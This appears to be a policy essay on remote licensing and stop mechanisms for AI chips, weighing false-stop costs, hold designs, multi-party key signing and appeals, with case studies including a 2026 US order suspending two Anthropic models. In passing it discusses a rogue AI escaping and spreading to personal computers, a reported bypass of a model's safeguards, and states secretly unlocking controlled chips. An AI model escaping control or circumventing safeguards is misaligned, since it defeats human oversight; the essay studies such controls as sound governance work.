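The calculation above covers a single round of checks. If the monitor repeated the checks every day, and its errors were independent from one day to the next, it would order about 18,000 false stops a year, and the average honest facility would lose nearly two days. The benefit would shrink quickly because most violators would be gone after the first round. On the second day, the expected number of violators left would be 0.25, and about 0.47% of that day's stops would be correct, just below the exact threshold of 0.48%. From then on, unless new violators appeared, the pauses would do more harm than they prevented.

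So even if each error does little harm, the total harm can be large, especially if the authority that orders the stops does not bear the losses. OpenAI bears the losses when it interrupts its own tests by mistake, but a regulator would impose them on others. Requiring the regulator to compensate owners for false stops would give it a reason to improve the monitor or use it less often.

The errors may also be correlated. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% could mean that 50 of 10,000 facilities stop on a typical day, or that all 10,000 stop on one day in every 200. The average is the same, but the second case does more harm because customers can't switch to another facility. Correlated errors are quite likely if every facility uses the same classifier and a popular new program resembles a forbidden one.

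Hugging Face ran into a small version of this problem during its investigation. It first tried to analyse the attackers' logs with leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to switch to a freely downloadable model on its own machines. A chip-level monitor that made the same mistake could have stopped those machines as well.

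Aarne and Petrie suggest a safeguard that would reduce the harm from a mass stop. Chips could always allow some baseline of computing, such as any work on a small enough cluster with a slow enough network, or running specific models that authorities have already approved as safe. Hospitals and other essential services could then keep operating with approved models. But a monitor could not stop those models if they later turned out to be dangerous.

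A mass stop could also start or worsen an international conflict. If most of a country's AI chips halted on the same morning, its government would have good reason to suspect an attack, and it might retaliate before anyone found the software fault responsible. The risk would be higher if a rival's chips were still running. Temporary stops reduce this risk only if the government believes they are temporary. A licence lapse is safer in this respect, because the chips would give several days' warning.

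An authority would be most tempted to order a mass stop in the emergencies where speed matters most. Barnett and colleagues give as examples a data centre running a rogue AI and an AI being used in a large cyberattack. Stopping only the chips involved requires finding them, which they say could be very difficult or effectively impossible. An authority that knew an AI had escaped, but not where it was running, might decide to halt everything, though even that would not stop an AI that had spread to personal computers.

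Finally, a violator may resume after the pause. The $1 billion figure for D assumes that a correct pause ends the breach, but a pause alone only delays it. OpenAI, for example, took the compromised system offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials, but the evaluations resumed on 7 July and agents reached the internet again the next day. On the figures above, a one-day pause is worthwhile if at least 5% of correct pauses lead to a lasting end to the breach. That threshold is low, but meeting it requires someone to investigate while the chips are stopped.

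### Holds that expire and holds that last

A hold is a temporary stop that awaits human review. It can expire after a fixed time unless a human confirms it, or last until a human releases it. The two designs differ in effect only when review is late. If nobody reviews the case, an expiring hold lets a violator continue, while a lasting hold keeps an honest owner's chips idle.

OpenAI expects its staff to pause any activity they can't clear within half an hour, and it is working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the alert. Stopping when in doubt is sensible for a company's own experiments, where a false stop delays some research and the people who want it lifted can ask colleagues to lift it.

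For an outside regulator, the better choice depends on how likely the hold is to be correct, which in the example is about 9% for each facility the monitor flags. If a hold expires without review, the expected loss from letting a violator go is about $87 million. If it lasts, the expected cost to an honest owner is about $4.4 million for each further day. A lasting hold is therefore cheaper unless the review is more than about 20 days late.

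The answer reverses if a faulty or captured monitor stops all 10,000 facilities. Only 0.05% of them are in breach, so holding any one has an expected benefit of $500,000 but still costs $4.8 million a day. Lasting holds would then cost more than the harm they prevented after two and a half hours, and reviewers would need far longer than that to release 10,000 facilities one at a time.

A regulator could get most of the benefit of both designs by limiting the number of holds. Suppose the monitor could hold at most 100 facilities at once, and any further holds needed a human order. If its errors were independent, the number of false stops in a round would rarely be far from 50, so the monitor would hardly ever reach the limit. Reaching it would be a strong sign that the monitor had failed or that someone had captured it, and people could then suspend it. Chips can't count how many others have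 stopped, so a separate server would have to approve each hold. An attacker would need to capture both the server and the monitor to stop every chip.

Making all holds expire once the monitor reached the limit would be a mistake, because a violator on hold could then free itself by provoking false alarms at other facilities.

Expiring holds need one more rule, because a monitor could order a new hold as soon as the old one ended and keep a facility stopped indefinitely without any human decision. The regulator could forbid a second hold on the same facility within, say, 30 days unless a person approves it. The monitor alone could then not stop a violator again for a month, but the people reviewing the case could still act, and the violator could be denied its next licence renewal. The first hold should also be long enough for people to review the case. If it lasted only 24 hours and began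 on a Friday night, it could expire before anyone had looked at the evidence, whereas a 72-hour hold would last until Monday night.

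## Evidence from automatic stops and remote shutdowns already used

The error rates in the calculations above are invented, because no regulator has yet run licensed AI chips on a large scale. But companies and governments have stopped other things automatically or remotely, and five cases resemble parts of the proposed controls.

| Case | Trigger | Who decided | Who was affected | Time to restore |
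|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halts, US, March 2020 | A 7% fall in a share index | A fixed rule | Everyone trading US shares, four times | 15 minutes each time |
| Trading halts, China, January 2016 | Falls of 5% and 7% | A fixed rule | Everyone trading mainland shares, on two days | 15 minutes, then the next trading day |
| Devices that disable cars | A missed payment in the lender's records | The lender or its agent | At one company, at least 7,500 alleged wrongful disablings | Until the lender released the car |
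| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A faulty update | Nobody (it was an accident) | About 8.5 million computers | Hours to more than a week |
| Nvidia's mining limiter, 2021 | Signs of Ethereum mining | Nvidia's software | Miners who bought certain graphics cards | Nvidia removed the limit in October 2022 |
| Order on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | A report of a way around a model's safeguards | The US Commerce Department | Every user of two AI models | 14 days for some users of one model, 19 for the other |

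### Stock-market trading halts

US exchanges stop all share trading if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 pm halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day, without anyone having to decide whether the fall is justified.

The 7% rule halted the market on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, during the Covid-19 sell-off. Trading resumed after 15 minutes each time, and the index never fell by 13%, although it closed down 12% on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and other market firms later concluded that the halts had apparently calmed the market without doing harm. The exchanges were partly judging their own rule, but the outcome is at least consistent with the group's conclusion.

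China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit both limits. It hit them again on 7 January, when investors could trade for only about 15 minutes in total. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule that evening and said its harm had outweighed its benefits.

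The regulator blamed what economists call the magnet effect. An investor who expects a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck, which pushes the price down and makes the halt more likely. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described this in a theoretical paper in 1994. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, later modeled a market in which a halt rule makes prices more volatile and raises the chance of reaching the limit, especially as the price nears it.

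Both papers are theoretical, and the halts are poor tests. Three of the four American ones came within six minutes of the opening, so there was little trading beforehand to study. In China, the index fell from the first limit to the second within minutes of trading resuming on both days, as the magnet effect predicts, but frightened investors might have sold just as fast without a limit. The Chinese limits were also badly placed. The index had repeatedly fallen by more than 5% in a day in 2015, and the second limit was only two percentage points beyond the first, compared with six in the US.

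AI developers could have a similar reason to hurry. A developer that expected its licences to lapse might run its most valuable jobs first or move its work to chips without the control. A warning before the halt would give it time to do either.

The comparison with chips fails in several ways. An index is public and exact, so nobody can hide a fall or dispute it for long. A trading halt doesn't imply wrongdoing, so it can end automatically without an investigation. Investors also keep their shares during a 15-minute pause, whereas a service that depends on a halted chip is unavailable until the chip restarts.

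### Cars that lenders can disable

Some American car lenders install a device that can prevent the car from starting. If the borrower misses a payment, the lender or the company that manages its loans sends a signal to the device. Many of these devices can also beep as a warning. Disabling a car remotely is closer than a trading halt to what a regulator might do to a particular chip owner.

In August 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that polices lenders, sued the auto loan servicer USASF Servicing, alleging that it had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times and wrongly sounded warning tones more than 71,000 times. Some of the borrowers were not in default, or were already in contact with the company about a payment. The Bureau's examiners have also reported that other companies, which they did not name, activated devices against borrowers who were not behind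 on their payments.

These figures are allegations, and they don't give an error rate without the total number of activations. They do show that a disabling device can stop the wrong person even when it works perfectly. The signal was genuine, but the record behind it was wrong. A chip would likewise carry out a correctly signed command based on a clerical error. The figures also include more than nine times as many warnings as disablings, which suggests that milder responses can produce many more errors, perhaps because companies take less care with them.

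There is little published data on how long wrongly disabled cars stay disabled. In principle the lender can restore a car quickly by sending another signal, but the borrower first has to reach someone who can correct the record. A person who can't get to work in the meantime may lose wages or a job.

Car lenders can disable a car to pressure the borrower to pay, an incentive that a compute regulator would not normally have. Borrowers are also usually in a much weaker position than the owner of a data centre, who would have lawyers and direct contact with the authority. But an error about one cloud company could stop chips that thousands of customers share, rather than a single car.

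### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of a computer's operating system to watch for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent a small update to its customers' Windows machines. The update used 21 pieces of input, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it read memory it should not have, and the whole computer crashed.

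CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it, but many of those that already had it crashed each time they started, often before they could download a correction. Technicians had to start these machines in a special mode and delete the faulty file, and they also needed a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. CrowdStrike reported on 29 July that about 99% of its Windows installations were running again.

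This was an accident, not enforcement, and a halted chip need not crash. The firmware in Petrie's licensing scheme, for example, stops the chip's work but keeps looking for a new licence. The case is more relevant to faults in the control itself. If a bad firmware update left chips unable to check licences, issuing new licences would not restart them. A cluster of 100,000 chips, with eight in each server, has 12,500 servers. If each took a technician 15 minutes, the repair would need

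12,500 × 0.25 = 3,125 hours,

or about eight working days for a team of 50. Data-centre servers usually have a separate controller that lets staff repair them remotely, which could make this much faster, but only if the fault had spared that controller.

CrowdStrike sent the update to all its customers at once, and has since begun to release such updates in stages. If it had sent this one to 1% of the machines first, it might have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. Licences can have a similar protection if they expire at different times. Suppose that chips hold weekly licences with no spares, and the authoriser's server fails for 78 minutes. There are 10,080 minutes in a week, so the share of chips whose licences run out during the failure is

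78 ÷ 10,080 ≈ 0.8%.

These chips would also restart as soon as the server recovered. A failed authoriser is therefore much less dangerous than a faulty update, provided someone repairs it quickly.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find them. Nvidia responded with the RTX 3060, a card whose software detected signs of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Games and other programs ran normally. This is the only one of the five cases that restricted a chip based on its workload.

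Nvidia launched the card on 25 February 2021. By the middle of March, some owners could mine at full speed. Nvidia restored the limit on mining speed in later versions and extended it to other cards in May. Miners recovered much of the lost speed on these cards within a few months and all of it by May 2022, so the second attempt limited miners' speed for about a year at most. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia removed the limit the following month.

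Even a limit that holds for only a year may be useful if the aim is delay. But Nvidia had an easier detection problem than an AI regulator would, because Ethereum mining repeats one fixed, published calculation, whereas AI developers can train models in many ways and keep changing their methods. The limiter also only halved mining speed, so miners could make up for it by buying twice as many cards, as with the throttles in the Princeton simulations.

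In other respects Nvidia's task was harder, because it had sold the cards to the public. Many people could experiment on them at home, and anyone who found a way around the limit could share it online. Large AI clusters are in far fewer buildings, which inspectors could visit. But their owners would have more money and expertise than most miners, and could try to defeat the control in secret. Nvidia was also protecting product supply, not national security, and may not have made the limiter as strong as it could.

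Nvidia did not publish how many cards the limiter affected or how many legitimate programs it slowed by mistake. The case is therefore very weak evidence on false stops, though it is reasonable evidence on how long a workload restriction can last.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The fifth case involved AI directly, though people ordered the stop and no chip enforced it. On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of one AI model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

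Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including foreign nationals in the US and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

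### What triggered the order

The government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, said that the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method had exposed only a few minor software flaws.

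Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, the company says it received a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical information. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. In the one case where Fable had produced code to exploit a flaw, every model tested could do the same.

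Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to reach that conclusion, but some outsiders agreed. Anthropic showed the research to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't properly judge whether it had a better reason than the one Anthropic describes.

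### How a limited order became a total one

The order named foreign nationals, yet every American user lost access too. Chamberlain Hrdlicka, a law firm, points out that the effect would have been far smaller if Anthropic had collected its users' nationality, which it had not done, partly to protect their privacy. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew Anthropic lacked this data and wanted to withdraw Fable from everyone. The loss of access for Americans may therefore have been intended rather than a result of the missing data.

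A chip control could run into the same problem. A licence applies to one chip, but a cloud company may rent that chip to many customers in a day. If a regulator wanted to cut off only some of those customers, the chip would need a way to identify them. Otherwise, the regulator would have to rely on the cloud company or stop the chip for everyone.

### Two weeks to partial restoration, nineteen days to full

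The first relief came on 26 June. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but did not mention Fable. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. About 200 firms had been using Mythos earlier in the month.

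The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* notes that the restored access applied to Anthropic's own platforms. Anthropic said the large cloud services would follow as quickly as possible, and that it was still working with the government to return Mythos to its other partners.

Fable was therefore unavailable for 19 days. Switching it back on took about one day, and Anthropic spent the other 18 negotiating with the government and building a new safeguard. The delay was much longer than any in OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in. As in the control loop described earlier, most of the delay came from human review.

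Fable also returned with changes. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests, and says that it blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. But the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Lutnick said in his letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks". Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on standards for future models. The order was reversible, but the government used the time it was in force to obtain changes that will outlast it. An authority that can withhold licences for chips could bargain in the same way.

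### The documented costs

Most of the evidence on costs consists of descriptions and claims without monetary figures. The clearest example comes from Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion sued the government on 23 June and described its harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argued that a company that falls behind during a suspension can't catch up afterwards. Legion had an obvious reason to describe its losses in strong terms, and no court tested the claim.

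The order was intended to improve security, but it also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, while it was evaluating these two. CEPA argues that allied governments will conclude that the US can withdraw, without warning, AI services they depend on. That loss of trust could last much longer than 19 days, though it is hard to measure.

Anthropic has since told prospective investors that it could face similar orders again and that they could damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners at the government's request.

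### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

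Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thinks the concern about foreign intelligence services has a factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do, but it knows of no precedent for using the second ground to restrict every foreigner in the world.

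The main legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is a considerable stretch to call this a "release" of the technology, because the department said in 2016 that potential access is not enough. The department could reply that foreign companies can use a model's answers to train a copy. The essay responds that the comparable rule on releases to foreigners within the US does not cover software in machine-readable form, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

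Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the department had a plausible framework. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might qualify if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. The Harvard essay objects that the letter restricts the models themselves and does not mention particular answers.

Others defend the order as urgent. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls the government's case persuasive, because a quick and sweeping suspension prevents a possible leak while officials work out the technical facts. The threshold formula supports this reasoning when a stop causes little disruption, but that is hard to say of a stop that affects every customer for 19 days. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress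 that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

The critics have the better argument about remote access. Mayer Brown cites three opinions the department issued between 2009 and 2014 that treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote use. But no court has decided the question in this case. Legion dropped its lawsuit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A temporary stop can end before a court rules on it, so reversibility may make an unlawful stop harder to challenge.

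### Where the comparison with chips fails

The order stopped two models but not the computers that ran them, so Anthropic's customers could switch to its older models the same evening, and the company could use the idle chips for other work. Halting a chip, by contrast, would stop every model running on it.

Anthropic is also a known company, not a smuggler, and it obeyed within hours even though it disagreed with the order. A letter was therefore fast enough, and an automatic stop would have shortened the three days between the release and the shutdown by only a few hours.

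### Breadth, speed and recovery

In each case, the number of people affected depended on what the mechanism could distinguish. Trading halts cover everyone by design. The car lender's system could single out one borrower but could not detect a mistaken record, and CrowdStrike's system could not distinguish a machine in a hospital from one in a shop. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans. Nvidia's limiter was the narrowest because it detected only one kind of calculation, but it was also the only one that users defeated.

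Stopping was quick in every case, taking moments in the markets, a little over an hour for millions of computers, and a few hours when a government sent a letter. Recovery was as quick only in the markets, where the rule fixed the end of each short halt in advance and no one needed to be cleared first. In the other cases, recovery depended on whether a machine could still receive a correction or on how soon someone with authority agreed to lift the stop. The delay was mostly technical for the crashed computers, but for Fable the technical work took one day and getting agreement took eighteen days.

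## Who holds the keys and how a stopped chip is restored

The authoriser agrees to restart a chip that needs a licence by signing the licence with a private key. Whoever holds that key can restart a stopped chip within seconds, leave it stopped for months, or demand something in return for signing. The holder also has to protect the key from theft, because a thief could license any chip, and from accidental loss, because the chips may accept no other signature.

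### Manufacturer, government or treaty body

The manufacturer would be the most convenient authoriser, but it would be judging its own customers. It also has to obey its home government, as Anthropic did when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. In an emergency, the American government would therefore have almost as much control over a key held by an American company as if it held the key itself.

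The manufacturer keeps some of this power even if someone else signs the licences. An H100 runs firmware that Nvidia has signed, so Nvidia could release a version that skips the licence check or accepts a different key. Dividing the licence key among five governments would therefore achieve little if one company could still sign firmware alone. FlexHEG, the sealed-enclosure design, avoids this by requiring several parties to sign firmware updates too.

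A single government is a reasonable authoriser for data centres on its own territory, because it can investigate a suspected breach and its courts can overrule it. For chips abroad, it would have power over owners who can't vote in its elections and may struggle to sue it. China has already objected to American chips on similar grounds.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that either a national regulator or a treaty body could set quotas and issue licences. Foreign owners would have more reason to trust a treaty body, but its member states would ask who controlled the key, and the powerful ones would probably insist on a share of that control. Like any group of governments, they would also have to decide how many of them must sign a licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could accept a licence signed by any one government in the group, by a majority, or only by all of them.

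### The arithmetic of shared signing

Suppose N parties each hold a key and a licence needs signatures from k of them. A thief who wants to forge licences has to steal k keys. If r holders refuse to sign, N − r are left, and they can't issue a licence once N − r is less than k. The smallest number of refusals that blocks a licence is therefore

r = N − k + 1.

The two numbers, k and N − k + 1, add up to N + 1, so requiring one more signature raises the number of keys needed for forgery by one and lowers the number of holders needed for obstruction by one. (Aarne and Petrie give the number of votes needed to block as n − k, which is one too few.) The table shows the result for five holders. Its last two columns assume that each holder, independently of the others, has a 2% chance of having its key stolen in a given year and is unable or unwilling to sign on 5% of days.

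| Signatures needed (k) | Keys a thief needs | Refusals that block a licence | Chance of forgery in a year | Days a year without licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 9.6% | Almost none |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.4% | About 0.01 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 in 13,000 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 in 1.3 million | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 300 million | 83 |

On these figures, three of five is a good compromise. Requiring four would make forgery about 100 times less likely, but forgery is already unlikely with three, and owners would be unable to renew for about eight days a year. Spare licences would cover some of those days.

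Allied governments tend to refuse together, so the assumption of independence is optimistic. If three of the five holders are allies and k is 3, the allies can license whatever they like, and the other two can neither grant nor block a licence. If k is 4, the allies need one outsider's signature, and the two outsiders together can block everything. The choice of holders therefore matters at least as much as the number of signatures required. Because each licence is for a particular chip, holders can also refuse selectively. Under a three-of-five rule, three governments could stop one company's chips by refusing to renew their licences, while renewing everyone else's.

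Chip owners get the most protection if a chip accepts a licence from any one government in the group, because it would then stop only if every government refused. However, each government could license its own data centres indefinitely, so the arrangement could not hold a government to a limit it no longer wanted.

A chip can check a shared approval in two ways. It can store every holder's public key and count the valid signatures, ignoring duplicates, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes. Or the holders can each keep a share of a single private key and combine their shares to produce one signature. The second method suits very small circuits such as Petrie's security blocks, because the block checks only one signature. However, that signature does not normally reveal which holders took part, which would be a drawback for an owner who wanted to know which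 governments had approved a licence.

### Rules in place of case-by-case decisions

An authoriser that considers each licence separately can favour or punish particular owners. The FlexHEG proposal would replace much of this discretion with firmware rules that apply to every chip, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size. The main concern would then be abuse by whoever can change the rules.

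Aarne and Petrie consider it simple and workable to require every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, to sign each change. Smaller states could share a seat. Requiring unanimity makes it hard for one country to use the rules for its own purposes. But it also lets the approver least worried about AI risk limit how strict the rules can be, and agreement may be slow in a fast-moving field.

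If a supermajority could change the rules, it could target a rival with a formally neutral rule, such as one that throttles a type of chip or model that only that rival uses much. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto for this reason.

To make owners install new rules, each version of the firmware would expire, perhaps after three months, and the chip would lock if it had not received a newer one. The first versions might last only a month so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly. But if the approvers failed to agree on the next version, every chip would lock. An approver could withhold its approval to extract concessions, especially if it had secretly found a way to unlock its own chips.

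The proposed solution is to let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version of the rules. With three approvers, any two could then extend the rules by signing or block the extension by refusing, so two blocs could still act together against the third.

If extending the old rules took only one signature, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Attestation would expose the old firmware on chips that inspectors could check, but not on chips that the state claimed to have lost. Another proposal is to keep each approver's key inside a device that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

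A chip whose rules or licence had expired could fall back on a baseline ruleset, a minimum of computing that is permanently allowed, instead of stopping. Petrie and colleagues compare this baseline to a bill of rights. If it covered enough approved models, most chips that only run finished models might never need a licence, and owners would apply for one mainly to develop new models.

If owners had a permanent right to use a baseline, nobody could reliably fix flaws in it, such as an error in the code that measures the size of a cluster. *Technical Options* adds that the baseline's level is hard to choose, since a generous one would allow too much and a very low one would hardly differ from stopping the chip completely.

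A ratchet would go further by allowing the rules only to loosen. Designers could build one by making updates voluntary, because owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. This would protect owners from new restrictions, but regulators could not respond to newly discovered risks or force owners to install security fixes. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet could be suitable if a serious accident convinced governments to start with very strict rules and relax them gradually. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) uses "ratchet" for the opposite danger, that compulsory updates might keep tightening the rules, and proposes the permanent baseline as a remedy.

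States that distrust a common rule-making body could instead bind themselves. Each state would commit its chips to a ruleset for a fixed period, with no power to cancel early, and the chips would provide other parties with proof of the commitment. Two rivals could do this in stages, each committing perhaps a tenth of its chips at a time and waiting for the other to match it before committing more. If each side normally renewed well before expiry, a missed renewal would give the other some warning.

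### A mutual veto between blocs

Aarne and Petrie also consider giving each bloc of states the power to disable much of the other blocs' AI compute by withholding licences. A narrower version would apply only to new kinds of training run or much larger deployments, but it would be harder to build. They don't expect blocs to use this veto often. It is meant to give a bloc that is falling behind enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. They call the veto a less explosive variant of the sabotage threats in "Superintelligence Strategy" by Hendrycks and colleagues.

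Would rival blocs keep to such an agreement? Aarne and Petrie have a simple model of AI agreements in general, which they did not build for the veto in particular. It has two players, and the value to each of continued cooperation is 1. Let

- W be the value of winning an unrestricted AI race,
- d the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, and
- p the probability that the first side to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe.

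Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of 0. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth W × (1 − d) × p, and the agreement is stable if

W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

With W = 1.5 and d = 10%, p must be below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. Aarne and Petrie think reasonably fast detection would keep p below this limit, because the other side could respond before the first gained a large lead. The limit depends heavily on W. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperating (W = 2), it falls to 56%, unless the risk of catastrophe (d) is also much higher.

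An error in the paper makes agreements look safer than they are when the prize, W, is large. The paper says cooperation is stable for any p if the risk of catastrophe, d, is greater than 1 ÷ W, but its own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1 ÷ W. The two thresholds are equal only when W is 2. If W is 10, the published threshold is 10% and the correct one is 90%.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge several other limitations of the model. States would probably prefer defeat by a human rival to destruction, so losing should be worth more than 0. If it is worth 0.3, the limit on p in the first example drops from 74% to 68%. The model also treats a breach as all or nothing, although real disputes may begin with a refused inspection or an ambiguous report. The two sides may also start with unequal chances of winning. With W at 1.5, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would join an equal agreement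 only if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than about 17%. Otherwise the other side would have to offer it better terms.

Adding a veto changes p, sometimes for the worse. If both blocs depend on each other's signatures, the first to break the agreement loses its own licences too, which is a strong deterrent. But if one bloc has secretly freed its chips, it can stop its rival's chips and keep computing, and p could then be close to 1. So the veto stabilises an agreement only if both sides are confident that neither can bypass the control. Without that confidence, a simpler agreement to verify each other's work is safer, because a betrayed state could immediately use its own chips without restriction. Aarne and Petrie likewise conclude that verification would probably be more stable than binding rules, if it addressed the risks.

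A less dangerous form of the veto would apply only to chips used for research and development. Chips that run finished models for hospitals or power companies would stay under a baseline ruleset, so a dispute between blocs could not stop them.

### How the purpose could widen

Governments might introduce licences to prevent a few dangerous training runs and later use them for other purposes. Al Ramiah and colleagues present licensing as a way to pause dangerous AI development, but they also suggest refusing renewal when a chip enters a prohibited country, has links to a disallowed actor or falls under new export controls. Each of these grounds might be justified, but together they already turn a safety measure into a tool of trade and foreign policy. An authoriser could also refuse licences over a tax dispute or because it disliked the answers a company's model gave about the government.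 The chip would react the same way to every refusal, because it isn't given the reason.

Hardware can limit what an authoriser is able to do, but not why it does it.

| Restriction | Can hardware fix it? | What still depends on a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Only data-centre AI chips contain the control | Yes, for chips already made | That governments will not require it in other devices later |
| A licence needs at least k signatures | Yes, if updates can't change the number | That the holders decide independently |
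| A refused chip keeps some minimum performance | Yes, but flaws become hard to repair | That the minimum remains useful |
| Rules can only become looser | Yes | That the first set of rules is fair |
| Refusals are only for breaches of a compute limit | No | All of it |
| Similar owners receive similar treatment | No, if licences are discretionary | All of it |
| The authoriser restores chips promptly and without new demands | No | All of it |

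The arrangement in the second row is weaker than it looks. *Technical Options* allows an update to change who may sign later updates and how many signatures are required. A useful system probably needs this flexibility, since governments and institutions change, but it would also let today's signers remove a safeguard. Preventing that requires some code that no update can alter, so no update could fix a flaw in that code either. Designers also don't know how to write a rule such as "future rules must not disadvantage a particular country" precisely enough for a chip to check.

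Most of the protection therefore has to come from law and publicity. Aarne and Petrie propose that states write limits on the system into their national laws or constitutions. Publishing refusals with their reasons would also help outsiders notice when the grounds for refusal began to change. Petrie and colleagues point out that it is much harder to prove that the authoriser issued no licence to a certain chip than to prove that it issued one, because the licence itself is proof. According to *Technical Options*, proving that a key holder never signed a particular update would probably require evidence from every device that contains the holder's key.

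### From refusal to restart

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* leaves how authorities decide on licences out of its scope. A fair procedure would have to cover at least six steps.

The authoriser should tell the owner as soon as it refuses a renewal, rather than waiting until the chip stops. With weekly licences and one spare, the chip runs for another 7 to 14 days, which is ordinarily enough time to correct a clerical error before anyone loses service. The notice should identify the chips affected, the rule behind the refusal and the conditions for restarting.

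**Evidence.** The owner needs to see the meter reading, log or report behind the refusal. Anthropic said the order on its models gave no details of the government's concern, which made the concern hard to answer. Some evidence will be secret, but an independent reviewer with security clearance could examine it on the owner's behalf.

A seven-day deadline for the reviewer's first decision would fit within the notice period in the example above. The rules should also state what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline.

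**Appeal.** A body other than the one that refused the licence should make the final decision. A national court can order a national regulator to sign, but a treaty body or a group of foreign governments might ignore the court. A technical alternative is to give the appeal body its own key. Adding this key to the three-of-five system would make it a three-of-six system, so the chip would also accept a licence signed by the appeal body and any two of the original holders. If the appeal body sided with the owner, keeping the chip stopped would require four of the five original holders to refuse, instead of three. A thief would still need three keys, but 20 combinations would work instead of 10.

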